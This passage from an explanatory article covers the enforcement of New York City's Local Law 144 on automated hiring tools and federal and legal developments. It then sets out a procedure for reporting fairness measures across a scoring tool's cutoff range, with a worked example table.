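Local Law 144 remains in force, but the State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where DCWP had found one.

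The city promised improvements, and DCWP now has more money and staff. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to list their automated employment tools to prepare for tougher enforcement. Stricter enforcement would lead to more audits, but audits of scoring tools would still test the median.

Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. Several agencies affirmed in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing civil rights law applied to automated systems. Two years later, the government was moving to abandon the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. The city's rule describes its calculations as consistent with those guidelines but defines its own formulas, so a federal repeal alone would not remove them.

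Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that civil rights law is still one of the few ways to hold automated hiring systems accountable. Private lawsuits continue, and Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether vendors of these systems can face discrimination claims under state law. Vendors therefore still have legal reasons to know how their tools behave at the cutoffs their customers use.

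### A procedure for reporting

1. **State the operating point and the reason for it.** Give the cutoff both as a score and as a selection rate. "We use 0.3 because missing a good candidate costs us $7,000 and a failed trial costs us $3,000" is a reason that others can challenge. "0.5 is the default" is not a reason.
2. **Set the plausible range before testing.** Derive it from costs, capacity or users' settings, and record it before calculating any fairness measure on the test data.
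3. **Plot the gaps over that range.** Show selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates separately, because an average can hide gaps that cancel. Add bootstrap confidence bands, and list how many people in each group are in the test set, are truly positive and score above the cutoff. Publish the full sweep as a data file for readers who doubt the range.
4. **Show both differences and ratios.** They can move in opposite directions as the cutoff changes.
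5. **Retest on fresh data.** Keep the cutoff the same for the first retest, and repeat the whole procedure when the model, the cutoff or the mix of applicants changes.

For the employer, whose plausible range is 0.3 to 0.5, the two ends would look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged applicants selected | 160 of 400 | 90 of 400 |
| Privileged applicants selected | 420 of 600 | 300 of 600 |
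| Statistical parity difference | −0.30 (−0.36 to −0.24) | −0.275 (−0.33 to −0.22) |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.57 (0.50 to 0.65) | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.55) |
| TPR difference | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.20 (−0.31 to −0.09) |
| FPR difference | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.13) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |

The ratio is well below 0.8 at both ends, even allowing for sampling error. The TPR difference is smaller at 0.3, but its interval runs from 3 to 17 points. The employer would need about 2,200 applicants with known outcomes, including about 220 good candidates from the unprivileged group, to narrow that interval to five points either way.

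Once the system is in use, the employer can recalculate selection rates from any new round of applicants, but not true or false positive rates, because it doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. One solution is to offer trials to a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff and weight their results to represent everyone below it.
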